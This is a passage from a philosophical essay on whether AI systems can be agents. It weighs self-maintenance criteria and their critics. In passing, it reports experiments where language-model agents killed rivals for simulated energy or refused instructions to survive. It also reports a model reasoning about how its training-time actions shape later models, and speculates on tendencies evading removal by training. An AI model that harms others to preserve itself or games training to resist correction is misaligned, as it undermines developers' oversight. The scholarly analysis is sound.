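*Understanding Artificial Agency* by Dung proposes five dimensions of agency instead of a single test: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Goal-directedness is the minimum. A system is goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict or understand its behaviour.

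Comparing a bacterium with a coding agent shows how the dimensions can come apart:

| Dimension | *E. coli* | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably seeks some conditions and avoids others | Keeps working toward a result as circumstances change |
| Autonomy, meaning that it starts by itself and relies on learning | Starts by itself but hardly learns | Waits for a prompt but relies heavily on learning |
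| Efficacy, meaning that it affects the world without help | Affects its physical surroundings without help | Changes files and programs, often under a person's supervision |
| Planning | None | Plans over many steps |
| Intentionality, meaning that it acts for reasons it can reflect on | None | Disputed |

Dung says that one system has more agency overall than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the bacterium nor the coding agent has more agency than the other, which seems sensible.

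Dung regards ChatGPT as lacking even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A timer could start a coding agent every morning, but someone would have to set the timer. Dung does count computer-controlled video game characters as minimally autonomous, because they keep acting without separate prompts. An agent that ran continuously would therefore qualify too, even if someone had to start it, since someone also has to start the game.

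Dung argues that an account of agency should allow for agents with different origins and materials. An account that excluded artificial agents from the start couldn't explain how AI systems differ from one another in agency, and it would imply that a machine with the same behaviour and functional organization as a person was not an agent. This is a good objection to the view that only evolved or carbon-based things can act, but not to the dependence argument, which allows an artificial system to be an agent if it produces and maintains itself. If "functional organization" includes how the parts get replaced, Dung's imagined machine would have to maintain itself too.

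Butlin and Dung also disagree with each other about sufficiently complex language models that have learned only to predict text. Dung ascribes to them the goal of accurate text prediction, which makes them minimal agents by Dung's criterion. Butlin says they are not agents. So even without a requirement of self-maintenance, it remains disputed which AI systems qualify as agents.

### Agents that need energy in a simulation

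The dependence argument would apply more easily to an AI agent that could die. A system's stakes are real if failure stops or damages the system itself. They are simulated if failure changes something in a program that represents the system, and described if a text says that failure is dangerous but failure has no consequences.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where the program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and producing an offspring used 150. An agent gained 50 units by moving onto a square with an energy source. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill nearby agents and take their energy. The prompt included an explanation of how agents could die but no instruction to survive.

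In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could extend that by at most about 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

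Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50 percent. The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. With so few trials, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

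In another test, agents were told to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but its compliance fell to 33.3 percent when the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time. But these three got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so entering the poison may not have been a good way to reach the treasure, and an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have hesitated.

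Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks and refusals as survival instincts that the models absorbed from human writing. That origin is plausible, since people write a great deal about staying alive. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects genuine goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

The stakes in this experiment are simulated. When an agent's energy runs out, the program removes its position, energy count and recent notes, but the model is unaffected. If one GPT-4o agent kills another, the weights that chose the victim's moves don't change. An agent with 1 unit of energy left can also reason as well as one with 300, whereas a starving cell gradually loses the parts it needs to respond.

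The agent also gets information about its energy only from the text of the prompt. If the prompt listed 20 units when the program had recorded 200, the agent would presumably behave as though it were close to death. In Egbert's simulated cells, by contrast, the amount of catalyst directly changed how the cells moved, without any description of that amount.

The simulation also contains a small example of a self-renewing pattern. Each note lasts only three steps, but in a sample prompt printed by Masumori and Ikegami, an agent's last three notes are almost the same. All three describe assessing the surroundings, finding several energy sources and saving energy. The agent then stores another similar note and chooses to stay where it is. The pattern outlasts each note because the agent keeps writing it again. But the pattern does nothing to protect itself, and it has little to do with whether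 the agent survives, since the agent has 343 units of energy.

The experiment also separates Butlin's account from Dung's. For Dung, GPT-4o has survival as a minimal goal to the extent that ascribing this goal helps us predict its behaviour, although to predict it we would also need to know whether someone had called the situation a game. Butlin would ask what the model's training had rewarded. The experiment didn't train the models to survive on a grid, so on Butlin's account their behaviour there doesn't by itself show that survival is one of their goals.

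### An agent that pays for its own computing

An agent would have real stakes only if its own operation depended on what it does. Suppose an agent has a bank account, repairs software for customers, and rents the server it runs on for $40 a day. If it can't pay, the server's owner shuts it down. With $200 in the account, it can run for five days. It can take a job that pays after four days, but if it takes one that pays after six and has no other income, it will be shut down a day before the money arrives.

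Unlike in the simulation, the danger here doesn't depend on the text that describes it. If someone falsified the balance in the agent's prompt, the agent might choose the wrong jobs, but the server would still shut down when the real money ran out. If the agent switched to shorter jobs when its reserves were falling, it would also come close to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

However, only the running process stops. The weights and memory files survive, so the stakes are real for the process but much weaker for the other candidates.

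The server needs electricity whoever pays for it, so the shutdown is not entirely artificial, unlike the fuse that an engineer adds to a thermostat. Charging the agent for that electricity is a human arrangement, and the owner could let the agent run for free, but someone else would then have to pay.

The agent therefore has more than behavioural autonomy. It acts partly to keep its own activity going, so it might count as recursively self-maintaining in Bickhard's sense. But like the delivery robot that pays for its own repairs, it depends on parts that others make, so it still doesn't meet Moreno and Mossio's standard.

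It also matters who would be worse off if the agent stopped. If its owner set it up to earn a profit, the owner would lose income. If it has no owner and spends all its earnings on computing, nobody else need be worse off, except perhaps its customers. In that case it is harder to say that the agent's norm of staying solvent belongs to someone else, though the person who first gave it that norm might still claim it as their own.

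### Whether training can be self-constitution

In both cases the weights stay the same whatever the agent does. During training, the model's actions affect how its weights change. Højmark and Newman (2026), writing for the safety organization Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a language model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training could affect later models.

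If a model acted on such reasoning, it would help determine what it became. This looks like a counterexample to Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. The claim is true of a model in ordinary use, but not during reinforcement learning, when the scores for a model's actions determine how its weights change.

But a model can influence its own future without constituting itself. The developers choose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for changing the weights, and they supply the computers. The model contributes actions to the training process but maintains no other part of it. If the developers stopped training, the weights would stay as they were, so the model can persist without it.

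While a model is still being trained, the survival of a particular tendency can depend on what the model does, because updates can weaken or overwrite tendencies that earn low scores. If a tendency led the model to act in ways that training then reinforced, it would help to preserve itself, as a habit does. If the tendency also led the model to act differently when training was likely to remove it, this would come close to adaptive regulation. The tendency would be a better candidate for self-maintenance than a repeated note, because it is part of the model itself.

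To show this, researchers would have to find the reasoning in a transcript and also demonstrate that it changed the model's actions, that the changed actions altered the training updates, and that the tendency lasted as a result. Højmark and Newman noticed the reasoning while reviewing evaluations. If nobody trains on an evaluation's outputs, any effect on future models exists only in the model's description of its situation. The model's actions can affect whether the tendency lasts only if training uses them.

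It would still be unclear whether the tendency was preserving the same individual. The process that did the reasoning ends with the episode, and the later model may differ from it in many other ways. A person who practises patience to become more patient remains one living body throughout. The earlier and later models are connected by a chain of updated weights, which developers can copy, branch or restore to an earlier version. We could call this chain the agent, but for now it is mostly the company that maintains it.

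## Whether the criteria favour living things or explain nothing

Under almost every description, an AI agent does not maintain itself, so on the organizational account its action loop is not interactive autonomy of its own. That conclusion depends on the criteria being good. Critics have complained that the criteria suit living things too well, that gas leaks and simple computers also meet them, and that they are not useful in biology.

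### Criteria drawn from cells

The charge of bias can be put as an argument:

1. Theorists worked out the criteria for agency by studying cells and other organisms.
2. A criterion drawn from one kind of example may include features that those examples merely happen to share.
3. Rebuilding one's own parts may be such a feature.
4. So when a machine fails because it doesn't rebuild its parts, we learn little about whether it is an agent.

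Someone who had seen only sundials might define a clock as a thing that shows the time with a shadow. A pendulum clock would fail this test only because the definition is too narrow.

The claim about origins is largely true, since Moreno recommends starting from biology even to build the simplest possible agent. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, because throughout the history of life organisms have had to find food, avoid being eaten and make their own chemical components. The charge of bias is serious for an argument like this, because a machine could lack that history and still share whatever matters for agency.

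Favouring living things is less of a problem for the 2009 definition, which names no biological material and allows self-sustaining networks other than metabolism. The definition does not just separate living things from everything else. A factory of robots that rebuilt itself could meet it, whatever the factory was made of, while a mature red blood cell would have trouble meeting it because the cell can't replace its own proteins.

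The definition is neutral about materials, but it does build in survival as a goal. A change in the system's coupling with its environment counts as adaptive only if it helps to maintain some of the processes in the network. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider similarly describes Moreno and Mossio's theory as placing the norm for each part under one overall norm of continuing to exist. This suits organisms, which have to stay alive to do most other things, but not the running process of a coding agent, which ends when the repair is finished. Under the definition, finishing the repair can't count as the process's own success, however flexibly it worked.

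Fulda thinks this is wrong even for organisms, since an animal can malfunction and still live, just less well. Such cases, along with cases of self-sacrifice, are a good reason to doubt that every norm is about survival.

Defenders can reply to the charge of bias that every criterion of agency was modelled on particular examples. Butlin's criterion fits systems that learned from rewards and excludes *E. coli*, while criteria that require reasons or beliefs fit people best. If a criterion's origin were enough to discredit it, we would have to reject them all. A fairer test is how well each criterion handles cases its proposers did not have in mind.

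López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the criteria partly as instructions for engineers. They allow that artificial systems could have agency, and propose the name "neomachines" for constructed systems that partly produce their own means of sensing and acting. Such systems might be chemical, cellular or eventually fully artificial. But they describe the aim as "life-like agency," which leaves open whether agency can exist that is not life-like.

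### Gas leaks and panic attacks

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that organizational theories let in too much, whereas we would expect criteria that simply favoured life to at least exclude everything else. Garson is writing about biological function rather than agency, and he allows that the theories might work as accounts of autonomy. The objection still matters here because Moreno and Mossio explain an agent's norms in the same way as the functions of its parts.

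Roughly, these theories hold that a thing has a function if what it does helps it to persist or multiply. The philosopher Christopher Boorse raised a problem for an earlier theory of this kind. Suppose a gas hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but knocking them out isn't its function.

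Defenders have tried to exclude the leak in several ways:

| Proposed requirement | Why the leak fails | Garson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system can preserve itself by different means in different conditions (Schlosser) | The leak can only emit gas, whereas a mimic octopus can imitate a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake | Panic disorder also preserves itself by several means |
| Different parts contribute in different ways (Mossio and colleagues) | The leak has no such parts | The parts of panic disorder contribute in different ways |
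| The activity benefits the system (McLaughlin) | Nothing is good or bad for a hose | The theory must explain what it is for something to be good for a system without assuming values |

Panic disorder is the important case. Suppose someone feels lightheaded in a yoga class and takes it for the start of a heart attack. The fear makes them watch their body more closely, they notice more odd sensations, and they have a panic attack. They stay watchful afterwards, which makes another attack more likely. They also stop going to yoga, so they never find out that the posture was harmless. The watchfulness, the false belief and the attacks each help keep the others going. Yet psychologists describe panic disorder as a dysfunction, and Garson thinks it would be wrong to say that an attack has the function of making someone watchful.

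Rider replies that Garson has left out some of the theory's conditions, including the one that distinguishes closure from a mere cycle. On a frictionless billiard table, the balls could keep hitting one another forever, but the collisions don't make or repair any balls. The same distinction answers the leak example. The gas keeps people from sealing the hole, but a hole doesn't wear out, so nothing has to rebuild it.

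Panic disorder is harder to exclude, because an attack renews the watchfulness and the belief. Rider appeals to a rule from Montévil and Mossio, under which a set of constraints that belongs to a larger closed system is not closed by itself. The disorder belongs to a living person, so it doesn't qualify. A habit would fail for the same reason, though Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to allow for autonomous networks of habits within an animal.

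If they drop the rule to keep the habits, they may have to accept panic disorder too. Its parts would tend to fade if separated, and avoiding yoga changes how the person deals with the world in a way that protects the false belief. Read literally, the 2009 definition comes close to making the disorder an agent inside the person who has it. I think this is a better objection than the leak, and it applies to any account that finds agency in self-sustaining patterns of behaviour.

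### A computer that looks for its own fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that computers can be autonomous by the standards of enactivism, the school of cognitive science that grew out of Varela's work. They find three requirements for autonomy in that literature: circular organization, self-determination and precariousness.

They explain circularity with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air around the sensor, which closes the loop. They apply this to a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape. The head reads a symbol and, depending on the machine's internal state, may write a new symbol, move or change that state. If we treat the tape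 as the machine's environment, what the machine reads affects what it does, which in turn affects what it reads next. A machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would not have this loop.

Self-determination here means that a system's own structure determines what can affect it and how. A light touch changes a phone but not a marble table. Similarly, a 0 on the tape may lead one Turing machine to write a 1 and another to move on. The idea comes from Maturana, who thought it was true of every physical system. If he was right, self-determination can't distinguish autonomous systems from others.

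The distinction between living things and machines therefore depends mostly on precariousness. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and uses its computations to find more of it. Without those computations, the machine would run out of energy and could no longer compute. They claim only that this comes close to precariousness, and they leave aside whether such a machine would have norms or be an individual in the full enactive sense.

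Their argument succeeds against some versions of the theory. The thermostat and the ordinary Turing machine have feedback, but closure of constraints requires more. A thermostat's sensor, for example, doesn't build its radiator. The fuel-seeking machine also builds none of its parts, so it would fail Moreno and Mossio's test. But it might pass the 2009 definition, because each of its two processes depends on the other and its movements help keep both going.

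This makes it difficult to answer both the charge that the criteria are biased towards living things and the charge that they are too liberal. The obvious way to exclude the fuel-seeking machine is to require a system to produce its own parts, but that also excludes nearly every machine anyone has built, which is what made the criteria look biased. Defenders who relax the requirement weaken the charge of bias but must accept some fairly simple machines as agents.

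### Closure as a model

Rider thinks the search for a watertight definition is a mistake, and that we should treat closure of constraints as a theoretical model and judge it by the more specific models it helps biologists build. Similarly, the Carnot engine helped people understand what limits the efficiency of real engines, though it was never a plan for one. Rider draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that a model can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Closure is very general, so we should expect it to fit some odd cases.

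One of Rider's examples is a model of breast tissue by Maël Montévil, Ana Soto and colleagues. They grew mammary cells in a three-dimensional culture of fibres and modelled cells that could push on their neighbours, divide, move at random or die. The cells affect one another both directly and by reshaping the fibres, which then affect how other cells arrange themselves. Researchers can add or remove constraints in the model to see what each contributes.

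The theory of autonomy also helped to identify something missing from computer simulations of metabolism. Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo objected in 1999 that these simulations reproduced the network of reactions but gave the reactions arbitrary times and energies. A real cell has to coordinate reactions that run at different speeds, and store energy for later use.

Ecologists have also used a looser notion, "tendency to closure," to model the small ecosystem in a bromeliad plant. This let them describe what each kind of organism contributed without having to show that the ecosystem was fully closed.

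These are reasonable uses of the theory, although the tissue model might have worked as well if its builders had thought only about cells and fibres, not closure. Garson also anticipated this kind of defence. He points out that organizational theorists themselves test their definitions against flames and hurricanes, so they can't dismiss a counterexample just because it relies on a judgment about a case.

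Rider's proposal also weakens the argument against machine agency. If closure is a model that we judge by its usefulness, its failure to fit a coding agent shows only that we need another model for coding agents, not that they lack agency. To exclude machines, defenders of closure have to claim that it is part of what agency is, and they then have to answer the counterexamples.

### Whether agency explains anything in biology

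DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, object that the concept is empty even when biologists apply it to organisms. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A concept belongs in experimental biology only if it helps to explain or predict something.
2. Some goal-directed behaviour is adaptation, which natural selection and feedback mechanisms explain.
3. The rest is psychological, and occurs only in animals that can represent goals.
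4. Nothing remains for a general notion of biological agency to explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne's main complaint is that we can't tell what an organism's goals are by watching what it tends to do. Animals reliably end up dead from many starting points, and gravity keeps them near the ground, but we wouldn't call either a goal. We also can't rely on what seems good for the individual. In *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. According to DiFrisco and Gawne, we can only tell whether the frenzy is adaptive by checking whether these males have more offspring.

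In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball says that the paper he is answering "tilted at a broad target." Ball agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that mechanisms or natural selection can't explain agency. But organizational theorists don't have to claim that agency is beyond such explanations. Closure of constraints is itself a causal arrangement, and they can accept that natural selection produced it.

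DiFrisco and Gawne ask for a detectable feature, besides the outcomes of behaviour, that would fix what a system's goals are. The organizational account provides one, since we can investigate which processes rebuild the system and what those processes need. Falling to the ground doesn't rebuild an animal, so it isn't a goal. But the male *Antechinus* remains a problem, because mating ruins his body. Some organizational theorists include the whole lineage in the self-maintaining system, but this brings their account closer to the one based on natural selection and makes it harder to say what their account adds.

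Part of the dispute is about the word "agency". DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all living things could suggest they have a hidden self-awareness. Biologists could avoid this implication by talking about "regulation that supports self-maintenance" instead, but they would still have to show that the phrase helped them predict something.

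### Fulda's two requirements

Fulda thinks agency does explain something in biology, but that the organizational account can't show what. A scientific account of agency has to meet two requirements. The first, causal location, is to identify, without using words like "goal", the physical conditions that produce agency. The second, explanatory indispensability, is to show that an organism's goals explain something those conditions don't.

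The organizational account meets the requirement of causal location, because it describes how a cell's constraints rebuild one another. According to Fulda, it fails the other requirement because it turns explanation by goals into ordinary causal explanation. If we say that swimming helps keep a bacterium alive, we describe what swimming causes, but not what the bacterium would have done if swimming that way had not led to food. An explanation by goals is supposed to show that the organism would have taken a different action if its circumstances had called for one, and that it would have acted differently in the same circumstances if it had had a different goal.

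Fulda instead defines agency by this pattern. Fulda explains goals, affordances and repertoire (the range of things a system can do) partly in terms of one another. For example, glucose is the same molecule everywhere, but it is food only for an organism that can digest it.

This account doesn't explain how a system produces the pattern, so by itself it fails the requirement of causal location. Fulda therefore combines the two accounts, using an analogy with fluids. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all resist flowing. Physicists can study this resistance, called viscosity, without tracking each molecule, and separately explain how the molecules give rise to it. In the same way, biologists would first identify agency by its pattern and then use closure of constraints, which would no longer be part of the definition, to explain how cells produce that pattern.

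The proposal, though attractive, makes it hard to justify excluding machines. Fulda still holds that a guided missile's goals are derivative. But if the pattern defines agency, and a missile shows the pattern, the missile should qualify. Honey and water are both viscous, and nobody calls either one viscous only in a derivative sense. To treat the missile differently, Fulda has to bring in where its goals came from or what maintains it, and neither is part of the pattern.

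The pattern is also less common in simple organisms than Fulda suggests. He says that a bacterium swimming toward glucose would have used another part of its repertoire if one pathway had failed. But the bacteria without CheA that Kargeti and colleagues studied never regained chemotaxis. *E. coli* can cope with far more changes in its surroundings than in itself.

### Measuring self-production

López-Díaz and Gershenson accept much of DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism and try to answer it with measurements. They propose six "operational signatures," three of which they consider necessary for agency.

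The first is the semantic closure index, which measures how far a system makes the parts that turn signals into action. Each part i gets a weight W(i) for how much the system's survival depends on it:

index = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

internal(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the part and 0 if not, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Suppose a robot uses a light sensor with weight 3, a motor controller with weight 2 and a bumper switch with weight 1. If it can rebuild only the switch, its index is 1/6, or about 0.17. If it could also make light sensors, the index would rise to 4/6, or about 0.67. A cell that made all its functional parts would score 1. A robot and its repair shop taken together might also score 1, so researchers have to choose the system's boundary before they measure.

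Another signature measures how well sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing. A thermostat could do well on this, so López-Díaz and Gershenson don't treat it as enough. To test for the third signature, anticipation, researchers would check whether something inside the system improves predictions of how well the system will survive, and whether disrupting it makes the system's later actions worse. They would also need a comparison disruption that caused the same general damage and energy loss, so that they didn't mistake a weakened system for one that could no longer anticipate.

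The remaining signatures cover whether a system creates new ways of interacting with its environment, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying viable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also say what would count against their proposal. Their measures would be too permissive if they gave a high agency score to the polymer vesicles chemists have made, which are tiny artificial compartments that grow and reproduce. The measures would be too weak if groups of living cells that can reorganize themselves scored no higher than fixed regulators. So far these are expectations, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the programme as preliminary.

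The measures make it possible to test whether a system maintains itself, which is progress. But the semantic closure index counts self-production by design, so we learn little from a coding agent's low score beyond the fact that people and other machines made its parts. To show that the concept explains something, researchers would have to find that a high score predicts some further fact, such as how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions.

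Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells coped with a new poison, but they didn't need self-production to do so. We still need a prediction that depends on self-production.

### Two swimmers that behave alike

Suppose an engineer builds a tiny robot that runs on sugar. It swims at the same speed as a bacterium, and both turn less often when their energy production is rising, so they gather in the same places. The bacterium makes its own parts, while the robot's come from a workshop. If self-maintenance matters, some interventions should make the two diverge:

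| Intervention | Bacterium | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sugar with a similar substance that neither can use | Leaves the area | Leaves the area |
| Supply sugar but no nitrogen | Swims at first, then deteriorates as it fails to replace its proteins | Keeps swimming |
| Break off the flagella or propellers | Grows new ones | Drifts until someone fits new ones |
| Remove all energy until unmaintained proteins would decay, then restore it | Does not recover | Starts again |
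| Reverse the response to rising energy | Tends to starve and fall apart | Tends to run out of energy but stays intact |

The useless substance is a control. Both systems respond to their energy supply, so they should behave the same way, and a difference would mean the engineer hadn't matched them properly.

The lack of nitrogen would take time to show. Suppose that half of the bacterium's receptors decay every two days when it can't replace them. After an hour, more than 98 percent would remain, and an observer would probably see no difference between the swimmers. After six days, an eighth would remain. Researchers would also need to check that the bacterium was failing for lack of new parts, for example by restoring the nitrogen before the damage was too great and seeing whether it recovered.

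Breaking the flagella and removing the nitrogen would test only constitutive autonomy, because a bacterium that had never been able to swim would also rebuild itself or deteriorate in these conditions. Reversing the response tests whether the system's interactions help to maintain its constitution, which the organizational account requires of an agent. Both swimmers would head the wrong way, but only the bacterium would lose the parts it needs to swim.

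A further test is whether the bacterium changes its search when it runs short of nitrogen, before its swimming gets worse. If it does, its need for new parts helps control the behaviour that meets that need. An engineer could imitate this by giving the robot a wear sensor that sent it back to the workshop when its propellers were failing. The two would then match again, but if the workshop closed, the robot would keep returning without being repaired, while the bacterium could still rebuild itself from any nitrogen it found.

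Researchers could try the same thing with a coding agent. If they deleted part of its harness, another copy with the necessary access might notice the fault and reinstall the missing files. If they removed a memory chip from the server, the agent might move to another machine or order a replacement, but it would need a working computer that someone else had made. Someone who thinks agency is just control could accept all of these results, but would say they show how a system gets repaired, not whether it acts.
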